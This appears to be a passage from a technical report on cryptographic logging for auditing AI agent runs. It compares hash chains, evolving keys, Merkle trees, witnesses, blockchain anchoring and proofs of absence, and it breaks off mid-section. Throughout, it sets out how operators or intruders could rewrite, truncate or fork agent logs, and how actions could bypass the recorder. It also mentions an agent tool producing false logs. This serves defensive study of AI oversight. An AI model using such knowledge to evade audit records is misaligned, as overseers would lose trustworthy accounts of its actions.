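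The comparison in *Hearsay* assumes an honest operator. The database that holds the ledger prevents the programs that write to it from changing or deleting rows, but its owner can remove that protection. If the operator of the disputed run owned the database, the operator could delete an upload command from both the ledger and the harness's log, then rebuild the hash chain. The comparison program would find no discrepancy. The operator could also have configured the proxy to skip some traffic from the start, which would leave nothing to delete. The proof by Zhao and colleagues applies here too, since two records that the audited party writes can't support its denial any more than one can.

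The model provider's copies are harder to dispute. Dai and colleagues retrieved them for all 708 model calls in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and the program produced the same findings from the copies. For the later runs with cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only 426 of the 584 calls. Those all matched too, but the other 158 calls had no outside confirmation.

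The researchers looked up each copy by the call's identifier. This confirms the calls an operator lists, but it can't reveal any the operator left out. To find omitted calls, the auditor would have to ask the provider for every call made from the operator's accounts during the 40 hours, and even a full list would not include calls to a different provider.

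## Which cryptographic log designs stop later rewriting, and by whom?

An operator that controls every record of a run can delete an entry and rebuild the hash chain, so an outsider can detect the change only if they already hold something that depends on the original entries. What they need to hold depends on who might rewrite the log. An intruder or agent that takes control of the logging machine partway through the run doesn't know the secrets the machine used earlier, but the operator may have known every secret from the start. The operator could also keep two versions of the log throughout the run and show one to a regulator and the other to its customers.

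### Keys that an intruder can't recover

Suppose an intruder takes over the machine logging the disputed run just after entry 1,500. If the machine signs every entry with the same key, the intruder can copy that key and sign a rewritten log. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, avoid this by giving each entry its own key and destroying the key after use. They had described the design a year earlier in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*.

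The design relies on a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that a program computes from some data and a secret key. Checking a tag takes the same key, so anyone who can check one can also forge one. Before the run, the logging machine shares a starting key, A1, with a trusted machine somewhere else. It then handles each entry in three steps, shown here for the third entry:

1. It extends the hash chain to cover the new entry: Y3 = H(Y2 | e3).
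2. It computes a tag, Z3 = MAC(A3, Y3), and stores it beside the entry.
3. It hashes the key to make the next one, A4 = H(A3), and permanently erases A3.

The intruder who arrives after entry 1,500 finds only A1501. The intruder can hash it to get A1502 and every later key, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse the hash function and recover A1500. The intruder therefore can't make a valid tag for a reworded entry 1,204. The trusted machine still has A1, so it can compute all the keys and find the entry whose tag no longer matches. The logging machine also encrypts each entry with a key derived from that entry's MAC key, so the intruder can't read the old entries either.

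Entries written after the break-in have no such protection, because the intruder holds the keys from entry 1,501 onwards and can log anything. Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect what a machine writes after an attacker controls it. Entry 1,500 is also at risk if the intruder arrives before the machine has erased that entry's key.

This protection of past entries is called forward security. Bellare and Yee, in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2003), formally defined it and gave proofs for systems with shared secret keys, then applied it to access logs. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008), explain that Bellare and Yee's logs change the key once per period instead of once per entry. An intruder could therefore alter any entry made since the current period began.

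An auditor also has to check every tag, not only the last. Schneier and Kelsey let a less trusted reader follow the hash chain and ask the trusted machine about the final tag alone, because the chain ties that tag to everything before it. Ma and Tsudik found a flaw in this shortcut. The intruder can reword entry 1,204, recompute the chain, leave the old tags on entries 1,204 to 1,500, and add valid tags from 1,501 onwards. The final tag still passes. The trusted machine detects the change only if it receives the whole log and tests every tag.

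If the logging machine always has a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine, Schneier and Kelsey recommend sending each entry there as it is written. Many coding agents have such a connection, so evolving keys matter mostly for entries waiting to be sent. Evolving keys also cannot stop an intruder from deleting the log file. Preventing deletion takes write-once storage or paper, and Schneier and Kelsey mention that the investigator Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

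Evolving keys do not stop the operator of the disputed run from rewriting the log. An operator who set up the logging machine could have saved the key A1 on the first day and used it to recompute every later key. Schneier and Kelsey suggest using their scheme on a computer whose owner might want to "rewrite history", but it works there only if the owner never had the chance to copy a key.

### Cutting off the end of the log

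An intruder usually cares most about the newest entries, because they may record the break-in. If the intruder deletes entries 1,490 to 1,500 and stops the log there, the first 1,489 entries still have an intact chain and valid tags. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack and found that all three earlier designs they examined were vulnerable to it. The trusted machine can't tell that anything is missing unless it knows how many entries to expect.

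Schneier and Kelsey's design partly addresses truncation. When a machine finishes its log properly, it writes a closing entry and erases the last key, so an intruder who arrives later can't forge a closing entry at an earlier point. A truncated log therefore looks unfinished. This is useful if the log should be finished, but a run that is still in progress or ended in a crash also has no closing entry. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) describes 2017 research on attackers who alter a log and then crash the machine to make the changes look like ordinary crash damage. Existing secure logs failed against this attack.

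Ma and Tsudik's solution is to replace the separate tags with one running tag for the whole log. For the third entry, the machine computes:

T3 = H(T2 | MAC(A3, e3))

The machine then erases the old key, the entry's own MAC and T2. An intruder who wants the log to end at entry 1,489 needs T1489, which the machine has already overwritten. The intruder has only T1500, which covers the entries they want to remove, and can't derive T1489 from it. They can only keep the whole log or discard it, and discarding it is detectable because the trusted machine knows that a log began. This protection depends on thorough erasure. If a backup holds an older copy of the log with its running tag, the intruder can restore that copy.

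With MACs, an auditor who can check the running tag can also forge it. Ma and Tsudik therefore keep a second running tag, under a different key, for the trusted machine. They also offer a version with digital signatures that anyone can check. On a laptop of the time, the fastest of three signature schemes took about 5.6 milliseconds per entry, and checking 10,000 entries took 21 seconds. Signing the disputed run's 2,000 entries at that speed would have taken about 11 seconds in total, spread over 40 hours. A failed check shows that something in the log is wrong but not which entry.

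### Committing to a log in front of others

If an operator holds every key, only something outside its control can prevent it from rewriting its log undetected. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) addresses the closely related problem of how to date a document when the dating service itself might cheat. It compares the task to keeping a laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert an entry later.

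In their linked timestamping scheme, a client sends the service only a document's fingerprint. The service returns a signed certificate with a serial number, the time, the client's identity, the fingerprint and details of the previous certificate. When the next request arrives, the service tells the first client who sent it. Anyone who doubts the date can ask the next client for their certificate, which must contain the fingerprint of the first client's document, and can follow the chain from client to client as far as they like.

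To backdate a document, the time-stamping service would have to insert the document's fingerprint into certificates that other people already hold. To postdate one, it would need fingerprints from requests that have not yet arrived. The only fraud Haber and Stornetta could see was a fake chain of clients so long that even the most suspicious challenger would give up checking it.

Publication makes even that impractical. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992), Bayer, Haber and Stornetta suggested printing a daily fingerprint in newspaper advertisements, which libraries around the world would keep on microfilm. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995. A 2020 post on the research blog Decentralized Thoughts, *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, has 2018 photographs of Haber with that day's fingerprint in the *New York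 Times*.

The operator of the disputed run could have sent the latest fingerprint of its log to a timestamping service every hour. If it reworded entry 1,204 a month later, the altered log would no longer match the stamped fingerprints. But a stamp shows only that the log existed in that form by a certain time, so an operator could still write a false entry and get a valid stamp for it a minute later.

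### Merkle trees and short proofs

A single fingerprint for the whole log is awkward for an auditor who wants to check one entry, because recomputing it takes all the others. Bayer and colleagues solved this with a hash tree, now usually called a Merkle tree after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. The keeper hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one value, the root, remains. For four entries:

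a = H(H(e1) | H(e2))

b = H(H(e3) | H(e4))

root = H(a | b)

Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains that changing any record changes its hash and every hash above it, up to the root. The log's keeper signs the root and distributes it as a checkpoint.

To prove that e3 is in the log, the keeper gives the auditor e3, H(e4) and a. The auditor hashes e3, combines the result with H(e4) to get b, combines a with b to get the root, and compares this with the checkpoint. This is an inclusion proof. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to it, so for a million entries it needs:

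log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20 hashes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

For the disputed run's 2,000 entries, 11 hashes (352 bytes) are enough, and the auditor doesn't have to see any other entry.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the log had four entries at one checkpoint and eight at the next. The new root is H(old root | c), where c is the hash covering entries 5 to 8. The keeper supplies c, and an auditor who kept the old root computes H(old root | c) and checks that it matches the keeper's new root. If the keeper had altered any of the first four entries, the left half of the new tree would have a different root from the old log, and the keeper could not find a c that made the auditor's result match. Other pairs of log sizes can need a few more hashes.

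*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes the history tree, a tamper-evident log designed for a keeper that nobody trusts. Crosby and Wallach tested it on a log of 80 million events, made by replaying four million events from their department's servers 20 times. A proof that a randomly chosen event was in the log averaged 3,100 bytes, whereas with a hash chain the auditor would have needed an average of 40 million hashes, or 800 MB. Consistency proofs ranged from 1,200 bytes for checkpoints about two events apart to 2,500 bytes for checkpoints two million events apart. The history tree's proofs are larger than the number of hashes would suggest, partly because each node also carries 20 bytes of searchable labels.

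The proofs protect the log only if someone requests them. Crosby and Wallach stress that a keeper who knows nobody will check a checkpoint can tamper with the entries it covers. Their clients therefore pass every checkpoint they receive to an auditor immediately. No auditor has to check everything, as long as somebody checks each checkpoint against the others.

An inclusion proof is also unsuited to checking a denial, because it shows that an entry is present. Google, describing similar structures, distinguishes checks that any client can make from full audits, which need the whole dataset and in practice are done by a few dedicated auditors. To confirm that no entry records a forbidden connection, an auditor would have to do a full audit, unless the keeper has arranged the tree in a way that allows proofs of absence.

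### The window before the next checkpoint

The operator can change any entry it has written since the last checkpoint it sent outside its control. The disputed run averaged 50 tool calls an hour, so about 50 entries would be open to rewriting just before each hourly checkpoint, or about 1,200 just before each daily one.

The right window length depends on when the operator might want to rewrite the log. In the disputed run, the customer table appeared for sale some time after the agent finished. Even daily checkpoints would have prevented the operator from altering the log in response to that news, except perhaps for the last day's entries if the operator never submitted a final checkpoint. A window of minutes matters more if an intruder is active during the run, or if the operator's staff notice a leak while it is happening.

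Shortening the window does not help detect a log that was false from the start, like those that aider produced in the experiments by Dai and colleagues.

### Different histories for different readers

Suppose the operator keeps two logs of the run, one that records a connection to a file-sharing site and one that omits it, and signs checkpoints for both. It shows the regulator the shorter log and its insurer the longer one. Each reader receives valid signatures, valid inclusion proofs, and a valid consistency proof between each checkpoint and the next. This is called a split view, and neither reader can detect it alone. They can detect it by comparing checkpoints, because the operator can't produce a consistency proof between the two logs.

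Crosby and Wallach describe two ways to share the checkpoints. Clients and auditors can pass them to one another, which is called gossip, or the log's keeper can publish them where everyone sees the same ones.

Certificate Transparency, the largest system of public logs, records the certificates that vouch for websites' encryption keys. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these certificates. In 2011, attackers compromised an authority called DigiNotar and used it to issue fraudulent ones. Google engineers then drafted a standard, published in 2013, under which authorities submit certificates to public Merkle-tree logs. The log returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a set time, currently 24 hours. Website owners, or firms they hire, watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

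The main browsers enforce Certificate Transparency by rejecting a certificate unless it comes with promises from at least two logs to include it, so an unlogged certificate is of little use against people with those browsers. A Merkle tree alone would not create this pressure to log everything. Agent logs usually lack it, because most servers that an agent contacts accept a request whether or not anyone has logged it. *Airlock*, the sandbox design that opens a new encrypted connection only after a remote log has accepted its entry, comes closer to the browsers' rule.

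With witnesses, readers don't need to find each other. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last checkpoint it saw from a log. When the operator presents a new one, the witness demands a consistency proof and co-signs the checkpoint only if the proof is valid. Readers then ignore any checkpoint without enough co-signatures. If they require signatures from four out of five named witnesses, any two accepted checkpoints must share at least three witnesses, so a split view would need at least three witnesses to sign both versions. If readers required only three signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough to allow a split view.

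Haber and Stornetta described an early version of this idea in 1991. In their second scheme, the document's fingerprint determines which clients must sign it, so nobody can choose friendly ones. If one client in ten is dishonest and the scheme picks 20, a cheat would have to try about 10²⁰ versions of the document to find one that selects only dishonest clients. The clients vouch for the date but don't check that entries have only been added to a log. Bayer and colleagues later sketched a combination that looks quite modern. A company chains its own records and sends a summary to a shared service, which gathers the summaries into trees and has randomly chosen participants sign the roots.

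### The Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, September 2026) combines several of these parts in a system for AI agents. For each action, the recorder writes a structured entry with eight fields: what the model proposed, which rules the proposal was checked against, who approved it, what ran, what changed, which sources the agent had consulted, which software versions it used and who delegated the task. The recorder deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning, so an auditor could not use the log to look for a written plan.

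The recorder then protects the entries in layers:

1. A hash chain fixes their order.
2. Every 100 entries, called an epoch, form a Merkle tree.
3. The recorder hashes each tree's root together with the previous epoch's value, so a missing epoch leaves a visible break.
4. It posts the resulting 32 bytes to a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly and that no single party can easily change.

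The full contents of the entries stay off the blockchain, and the recorder can encrypt each entry with a separate key. An operator can then let an auditor read three entries out of a thousand without revealing the rest.

To find out which attacks each layer detects, the researchers added the layers one at a time to an artificial log of 10,000 events and attacked it at ten positions, including the last two events. In the fork attack, they recorded a second, properly built version of the log from some point on.

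| Attack | Plain log | With hash chain | With Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleting an entry | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swapping entries | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Forking the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The bare chain's 90% detection rate for edits and deletions is a poor guide to how often it would fail in practice. Of the ten positions, it missed only the last event, which has no successor to expose the change. In a log of 10,000 events, that gap would still be one event. The trees closed the gap because the recorder had already fixed the last event's hash when it sealed the epoch. An attacker who can also replace the stored root could get around this protection, and Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that detecting a cut at the end of the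 log after a takeover requires a copy held elsewhere.

In the fork attack, the researchers built a clean second version of the log, and only anchoring detected it. This attack is the most informative for the disputed run because an operator who rewrites its log would do the same.

The full system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. The paper's abstract describes the larger figures as added to those of plain logging, but its measurements show they are totals. Either way, the disputed run's 2,000 entries would take a tenth of a second and about 1 MB. Most of the events were artificial, but the researchers also replayed 38 from real coding sessions and again found a small overhead.

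Anchoring 100,000 events would cost about $6,885 on the Ethereum blockchain or $2.30 on a layer-2 network, a cheaper network that settles its accounts on Ethereum. The researchers estimated these costs from assumed prices and the computation they measured on a test network. The disputed run would need 20 anchors, which would cost about $138 on Ethereum or five cents on the layer-2 network.

The researchers assume one event per second, so a window of 100 events lasts 100 seconds. At the disputed run's pace, 100 tool calls would take two hours. Anchoring every ten calls would cut the window to 12 minutes and raise the layer-2 cost to about 46 cents. Anchoring at fixed time intervals would be safer still, because entries would not stay exposed throughout a quiet period. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that an operator may also delay an anchor on purpose. The delay goes unnoticed unless somebody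 is watching for late anchors.

### Does the anchor have to be a blockchain?

Bindschaedler and colleagues make a limited case for the blockchain. They say a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits. If two organisations have already agreed on an auditor, a timestamping service or a transparency log (a public Merkle-tree log) may be cheaper and simpler. They reserve the blockchain for parties who have not agreed on anyone to trust. They built neither of the alternatives, so this case rests on an argument about trust, not on their experiments.

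The disputed run is a fair example of this situation. Before the customer table appeared for sale, nobody knew who would want to examine the log. It might be a customer, an insurer or a regulator in another country. Any of them can read a public blockchain, and the anchors would remain there even if the operator went bankrupt.

But strangers can check a timestamp too. They only have to trust that the timestamping service didn't help the operator cheat. The operator can make this easier to believe by having three unrelated services stamp every checkpoint, since all three would have to collude. Surety used a newspaper for much the same purpose.

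The blockchain also doesn't fully remove the need for prior agreement. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that a reader must know which blockchain account and which contract (the small program that stores the anchors) belong to the operator, and they suggest that the operator publish these in a signed statement. An operator could set up two contracts, tell the regulator about one and its insurer about the other, and maintain a split view even if the blockchain works correctly. Timestamping services have the same weakness, since an operator can have both versions of its log stamped. Witnesses can also be misled if the operator registers two logs under two names. With any of these methods, the operator has to identify its one official log before the run, in a place where every later reader will look, such as its customer contracts or a regulatory filing.

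The blockchain also doesn't store the log itself. If the operator loses the entries, the 32-byte anchors prove that a log existed but not what was in it. Keeping an outside copy, encrypted if necessary, solves that problem with any type of anchor.

A blockchain therefore seems sensible for organisations that have no institution in common. For a company with a known regulator and known customers, a witnessed log with two or three timestamping services should give equally good protection. Cost is unlikely to decide the choice, because it is only a few cents per run.

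### Each design against each adversary

All these methods protect entries already in the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a "non-goal" of the Agent Flight Recorder, because an action that bypasses the recorder never reaches the log. They suggest attested hardware as a future remedy.

| Design | Intruder or agent who takes over the logging machine | Operator who rewrites the log later | Operator who shows different versions | Shows that an unlogged act did not occur |
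|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed hash chain with no outside copy | No protection once the intruder has the key | No protection | No protection | No |
| Evolving keys (Schneier and Kelsey, Bellare and Yee) | Protects earlier entries, but not against truncation | No protection if the operator kept the first key | No protection | No |
| One running tag or signature (Ma and Tsudik) | Protects earlier entries, including the end of the log | No protection if the operator kept the first key | No protection | No |
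| Linked timestamps (Haber and Stornetta) | Protects entries up to the last stamp | Protects entries up to the last stamp | No protection if the operator has both versions stamped | No |
| History tree with outside auditors (Crosby and Wallach) | Protects entries up to the last checkpoint an auditor holds | Protects entries up to the last checkpoint an auditor holds | Reveals them if auditors compare checkpoints | No |
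| Witnessed log | Protects entries up to the last co-signed checkpoint | Protects entries up to the last co-signed checkpoint | Prevents them unless enough witnesses collude or the operator registers two logs | No |
| Public anchoring (Agent Flight Recorder) | Protects entries up to the last anchor | Protects entries up to the last anchor | Reveals them if all readers know the one official account and contract | No |

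## Can an operator prove an entry is absent without opening the whole log?

An auditor who has the complete proxy log of the disputed run can search it for a forbidden destination in seconds. But the operator has good reasons not to hand it over. The agent's searches may quote customer data or describe an unreleased product, and if one proxy serves the whole company, its log also shows what other employees and agents were doing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an audit trail may contain health records or legally privileged material about people who had no part in the work. Showing it to an auditor could break the same privacy rules the operator is trying to prove it followed.

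The operator would prefer to prove only one fact, for example that no entry names a certain file-sharing site, and keep the rest of the log private. Cryptographers have several ways to do this, all of which rely on a checkpoint that the operator gave to an outside party before the dispute began.

### Why a log in time order needs full disclosure

In an ordinary Merkle-tree log, entries are in time order, so the destination address an auditor is looking for could be in any of them. An auditor who knows that entries 1,203 and 1,204 are consecutive learns nothing about the destination in entry 57. *F-PKI* (2021), a design for website certificates, notes that a tree in time order can't prove absence efficiently.

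*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) proposes an agent log that orders actions by sequence number. It offers proofs only that an entry is present and that the log has grown without changes to earlier entries. At 10,000 entries, a proof of presence takes 448 bytes. To prove that an entry is absent, the operator would have to open all 10,000.

### Two neighbours in a sorted tree

One solution is to build a second Merkle tree, an index, with the destinations in alphabetical order. Suppose the proxy's 312 attempts in the disputed run were for four addresses: the package mirror, the search service and two sites that the proxy refused to contact. In order, they are:

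- d1: docs.example
- d2: mirror.example
- d3: search.example
- d4: wiki.example

The operator computes the root and includes it in the checkpoint:

a = H(H(d1) | H(d2))

b = H(H(d3) | H(d4))

root = H(a | b)

Later, an auditor asks about files.example, a file-sharing site. In alphabetical order it would come between docs.example and mirror.example, so the proof works like this:

1. The operator sends d1, d2 and b, and states that the two addresses are in positions 1 and 2 of four.
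2. The auditor computes a from the two addresses, combines it with b, and checks that the result matches the root in the checkpoint.
3. The auditor checks that the positions are consecutive and that files.example falls between the two addresses.

There is no position between 1 and 2, so the index has no entry for files.example. Without the positions, the operator could send d1 and d3 and hide whatever lies between them. For this reason, *A BUD You Can Count On* (2026), a design for blockchain records, includes both the positions and the number of entries in its proofs. If the missing address would come before the first entry or after the last, the operator needs to show only that end of the list.

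These proofs stay small. For an index of 80 million addresses, the auditor would need at most two paths of 27 hashes, or about 1.7 kB in total.

A file-sharing site may also use many addresses, such as upload.files.example. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (2017) supports wildcard queries because website owners want to know about every certificate under their domain. If the index sorts addresses starting from the right, all those under files.example are grouped together, and one pair of neighbouring entries can prove that all of them are absent.

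The proof reveals the neighbouring entries. Here the auditor learns that the agent tried to reach docs.example, which is probably harmless, but in a larger index a neighbouring entry might name another customer's private server.

### An empty place in a sparse tree

A sparse Merkle tree avoids revealing neighbours by giving every possible address a fixed place, determined by the address's hash. With a 256-bit hash, the tree has 2²⁵⁶ places, too many to store. But almost all of them are empty, and empty regions of the same size have the same hash, so a program can compute those hashes once and reuse them.

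A three-bit hash gives a tree small enough to follow by hand, with places 0 to 7. Suppose mirror.example is in place 1, search.example in 4, docs.example in 6 and wiki.example in 7. The hash of files.example is 2, and places 2 and 3 are both empty. Let E be the hash of an empty place, p the hash covering places 0 and 1, and q the hash covering places 4 to 7. Then:

root = H(H(p | H(E | E)) | q)

The operator sends p and q, and the auditor combines them with E, which it already knows, to compute the root. If that root matches the checkpoint, place 2 is empty, so files.example is not in the index. The operator hasn't named any other address. *Efficient Sparse Merkle Trees* (Dahlberg, Pulls and Peeters, 2016) reports generating proofs for a full-sized tree in under 4 milliseconds.

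### Does the index cover every entry?

An operator could cheat with either tree by leaving files.example out of the index even though the log contains it, or by putting the address where a search would not reach it. In either case, the proofs of absence would pass. The auditor therefore needs evidence that the operator built the index correctly from every entry in the log.

The simplest solution is to let one trusted person read everything in confidence. A court-appointed expert, for example, could rebuild the index from the full log, compare its root with the operator's, and sign the result. Everyone else could then rely on short proofs. *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency systems, describes a log-backed map, which records every signed root of the index in a time-ordered log. Readers can use that log to check that they have the same index as the auditors.

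Alternatively, the recorder can build the index itself. *vCause* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for companies that keep their computers' event logs with a cloud provider they don't fully trust. Software on each computer indexes the events, signs the index's root and sends both to the cloud. If the provider later drops an event, its answers no longer match the signed root. This protects an auditor against the provider storing the log, but not against whoever controls the recorder, which in the disputed run is the operator.

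### Complete answers to broader questions

An auditor may want to see every connection from a certain hour, rather than check a single address. The operator could return ten genuine entries, each with a valid proof, and withhold an eleventh. Song and colleagues call this the completeness problem in retrieving entries from an ordinary transparency log.

With an index sorted by time, the operator can return every entry in the hour, plus the last entry before it and the first entry after it. If their positions are consecutive, no entry is missing. *Dynamic Merkle B-tree with Efficient Proofs* (2020) describes a proof of absence as the special case in which the range is empty.

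Song and colleagues built a system that can answer broader queries. It finds a file, process or connection at a given time, then returns everything that influenced it and everything it influenced, with hashes that expose any omission. An auditor of the disputed run could ask for everything the customer table influenced. If the complete answer contained no network connection, that would support the operator's denial far better than a search for one address, provided the recorder had captured every step.

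The system processed 25 million events in two minutes and took 49 milliseconds to produce a proof for a result with 100,000 items. It slowed the monitored computers by less than 1%. However, it doesn't hide anything in the answer from the person asking, because Song and colleagues left confidentiality out of scope.

### Key directories

Proofs of absence already have a practical use in directories for encrypted messaging, which list the public key for encrypting messages to each user. A dishonest messaging service could list its own key under Alice's name and read the messages meant for her. *CONIKS* (Melara, Blankstein and colleagues, 2015) proposed that the service regularly publish the signed root of a tree in which every name has a fixed place. After each update, Alice's software checks that her entry has the right key. A person who isn't registered can check that their name has no entry.

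Even with billions of users, each person would download less than 20 kB a day to check their own entry, and the design hides the other names in the directory. *TAP* (2022) describes a later system, Merkle², that combines a tree ordered by time with trees ordered by name. This combination makes it easier to check that the directory has only grown.

This works well because Alice knows what her entry should be. Nobody outside the operator knows which destinations should be in the disputed run's index, except perhaps the destinations' owners. The company behind files.example could ask for a proof that its address is absent. If its server log recorded a visit from the sandbox, the company would have the operator's signed denial and a record that contradicts it.

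### Proving that every entry follows a rule

Looking up one address at a time doesn't help if the auditor can't name the address. The operator would do better to prove that every request the proxy forwarded went to a destination on the permitted list. A zero-knowledge proof can do this without revealing the entries.

*Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) explains that such a proof convinces someone that a program, run on a certain input, gave a certain output, and reveals nothing else. For the disputed run, the program would take the secret log as input and do three things:

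1. Recompute the checkpoint from the entries, so that the operator can't leave any out or change them.
2. Compare the destination of each request that the proxy forwarded with the public list of permitted ones.
3. Output the number of forwarded requests whose destinations are not on the list.

The operator publishes the output, zero, with the proof. To generate the proof, software turns the whole computation into a large system of additions and multiplications. A zero-knowledge virtual machine does this for ordinary programs, so nobody has to design the system by hand. An error in this software could let an operator prove something false.

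*Towards Verifiable Network Telemetry without Special Purpose Hardware* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system close to what the disputed run needs. In the paper's simulation, four routers published a hash of their traffic records every five seconds. The network's owner then proved that it had built an index from all of those records, and that its answer to a query about the index was correct. Because of the first proof, no trusted person has to check the index.

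Proving a single fact is much faster. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) proves that a secret number, such as the value of a client's order, is below a limit. *VerfGraph* (2026) proves that answers to queries about a database of connected items are correct.

| What the operator proves | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number is below a limit (Gopalakrishna) | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms | 608 bytes |
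| An index includes all 3,000 network records (An and colleagues) | 87 minutes | 3 ms | 256 bytes, or 346 kB with its public output |
| A query of that index gave the stated answer (An and colleagues) | 16 minutes | 3 ms | 256 bytes |
| A query of a graph database gave the stated answer (*VerfGraph*) | Grows with the database | Milliseconds | Under 1 MB |

If the times for the network records grow in proportion to their number, the proxy's 312 attempts would take about nine minutes to index and two to query, which is acceptable after an incident. A company-wide log of a million entries would take about 20 days to index on the same 16-core machine. An and colleagues expect large improvements because most of the time is spent hashing. Indexing 3,000 records takes about 35,000 hashes, and they cite a specialised proof system that handles 600,000 hashes a second on a laptop, though they haven't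 used it yet.

Gopalakrishna's method could also support the operator's claim about how much data left. It uses commitments, which fix a number without revealing it, and anyone can add two commitments to get a commitment to the sum. The proxy could publish a commitment to the size of each of the 300 requests. The auditor would add the commitments, and the operator would prove that the total was at most 600 kB without revealing any individual size. The operator would also have to prove that no size was negative, since a falsely reported negative size could cancel out a large upload. At 6.2 milliseconds each, 300 such proofs would take about two seconds.

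### What a rule can check

A program can apply a rule only to what the log records. This limit matters in the system described in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026), where a program checks an agent's recorded tool calls against rules that the agent's provider has promised it will follow. One rule forbids sending data to anyone outside a given list. The provider deposits money to compensate users if the agent breaks the rules.

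In three sets of tests, the program detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that had one. Changing the test software to record more details in separate fields raised the figure to 79.8%. All of that gain came from customer-service tasks, where, for example, the agent could now ask for permission through a special tool instead of in conversation. The program also raised false alarms. For example, it flagged an email that a user had asked the agent to send to their wife, because her address was in the user's instructions but not on the list. A zero-knowledge proof that the program found no violations would have the same errors.

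Hua and colleagues note that their system can require a user to approve an exact shell command but can't check what the command did. The agent in the disputed run did much of its work through a shell, so the operator should apply the rule to the proxy's log, where every entry has a destination.

Some rules can't be reduced to fields. Jing and Qi (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents*, prove facts such as the format of an agent's messages and how much text it processed, but these don't show whether a message contained customer data. A language model could judge that, but the operator would then have to prove that the model ran correctly. Gopalakrishna cites about 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. The proof would also show only what the model concluded, which could be wrong.

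Zero-knowledge proofs are also a slow substitute for a trusted reader. The verifier Hua and colleagues use reads the full log and checks 10,000 records in about 0.3 seconds. They suggest a zero-knowledge proof for cases where nobody is trusted to read the log, but have not built one. If the operator and the auditor can agree on an expert who will keep the log confidential, they should probably have that expert read it instead.

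### Opening only some of the entries

The Agent Flight Recorder allows another way to protect a log, which is to encrypt each entry with its own key and hand over only some of the keys. A master secret generates a key for each group of 100 entries, and each group's key generates the keys for its entries. An auditor who has one entry's key can't derive any other. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that this protection fails if a court makes the operator hand over a group's key, because that key opens all 100 entries.

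Selective disclosure works well for proving that something happened. If the operator claims that a person approved an upload, it can open the entry that records the approval. But selective disclosure works badly for proving that no upload took place, because the operator chooses which entries to open and can leave the entry for an upload closed.

Letting the auditor choose entries at random helps little when violations are rare. Suppose the proxy wrongly forwarded one of the 312 attempts to a forbidden site. If the auditor opens 31 of them, the chance of finding it is about 10%. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to open 297, which is nearly the whole log.

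The operator can prove absence by opening the same field in every entry. The Agent Flight Recorder leaves tool names and times unencrypted, so an auditor with all 2,000 records could confirm, without reading any arguments, that none was a call to the email tool. *Mandato* (2026), a system that enforces signed permissions for agents, stores sensitive arguments as hash commitments that the operator can open later. If the proxy committed to each field separately, the operator could open the destination and outcome of all 312 attempts and keep the search text hidden.

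This is probably the best option for the disputed run. It needs no index and no lengthy computation, and it reveals only four addresses, how often the agent tried each one and whether the proxy forwarded the request. The more elaborate proofs are worth the effort when the log covers many customers or the destinations are secret.

### Absent from the log or absent from the world?

With every method here, an operator can honestly prove that an entry is absent from the log even if the action happened. Suppose an installation script in the disputed run sent the customer table to files.example over a connection that bypassed the proxy. None of the proxy's entries would contain that address, so its place in the sparse tree would be empty. A zero-knowledge proof that the proxy forwarded requests only to permitted destinations would also be correct.

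The designers of these systems mostly acknowledge this. An and colleagues assume that routers record traffic faithfully, and Gopalakrishna notes that a proof applies to the number someone committed to, which may not match the original source. *Mandato* says that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator, but this can be true only of actions that reached its recorder.

*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a system that permits an action only after saving a record of it. But if an installation script can open a connection without asking for permission, that connection leaves no entry, so the operator also has to show that the script couldn't do this.

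## Can trusted hardware or re-execution show that nothing bypassed the log?

An operator has two ways to show that an installation script did not open an unrecorded connection. The operator can make the recorder the sandbox's only exit and use trusted hardware to prove which software the recorder was running. Or the operator can save everything that entered the sandbox, so an auditor can rerun the same software and watch what it does.

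### An exit that records before it releases

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory, called an enclave, that even the computer's operating system can't read or change. They can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about which software is running there:

1. The processor computes the program's fingerprint as it loads.
2. The program creates a signing key inside the enclave and keeps the private half there.
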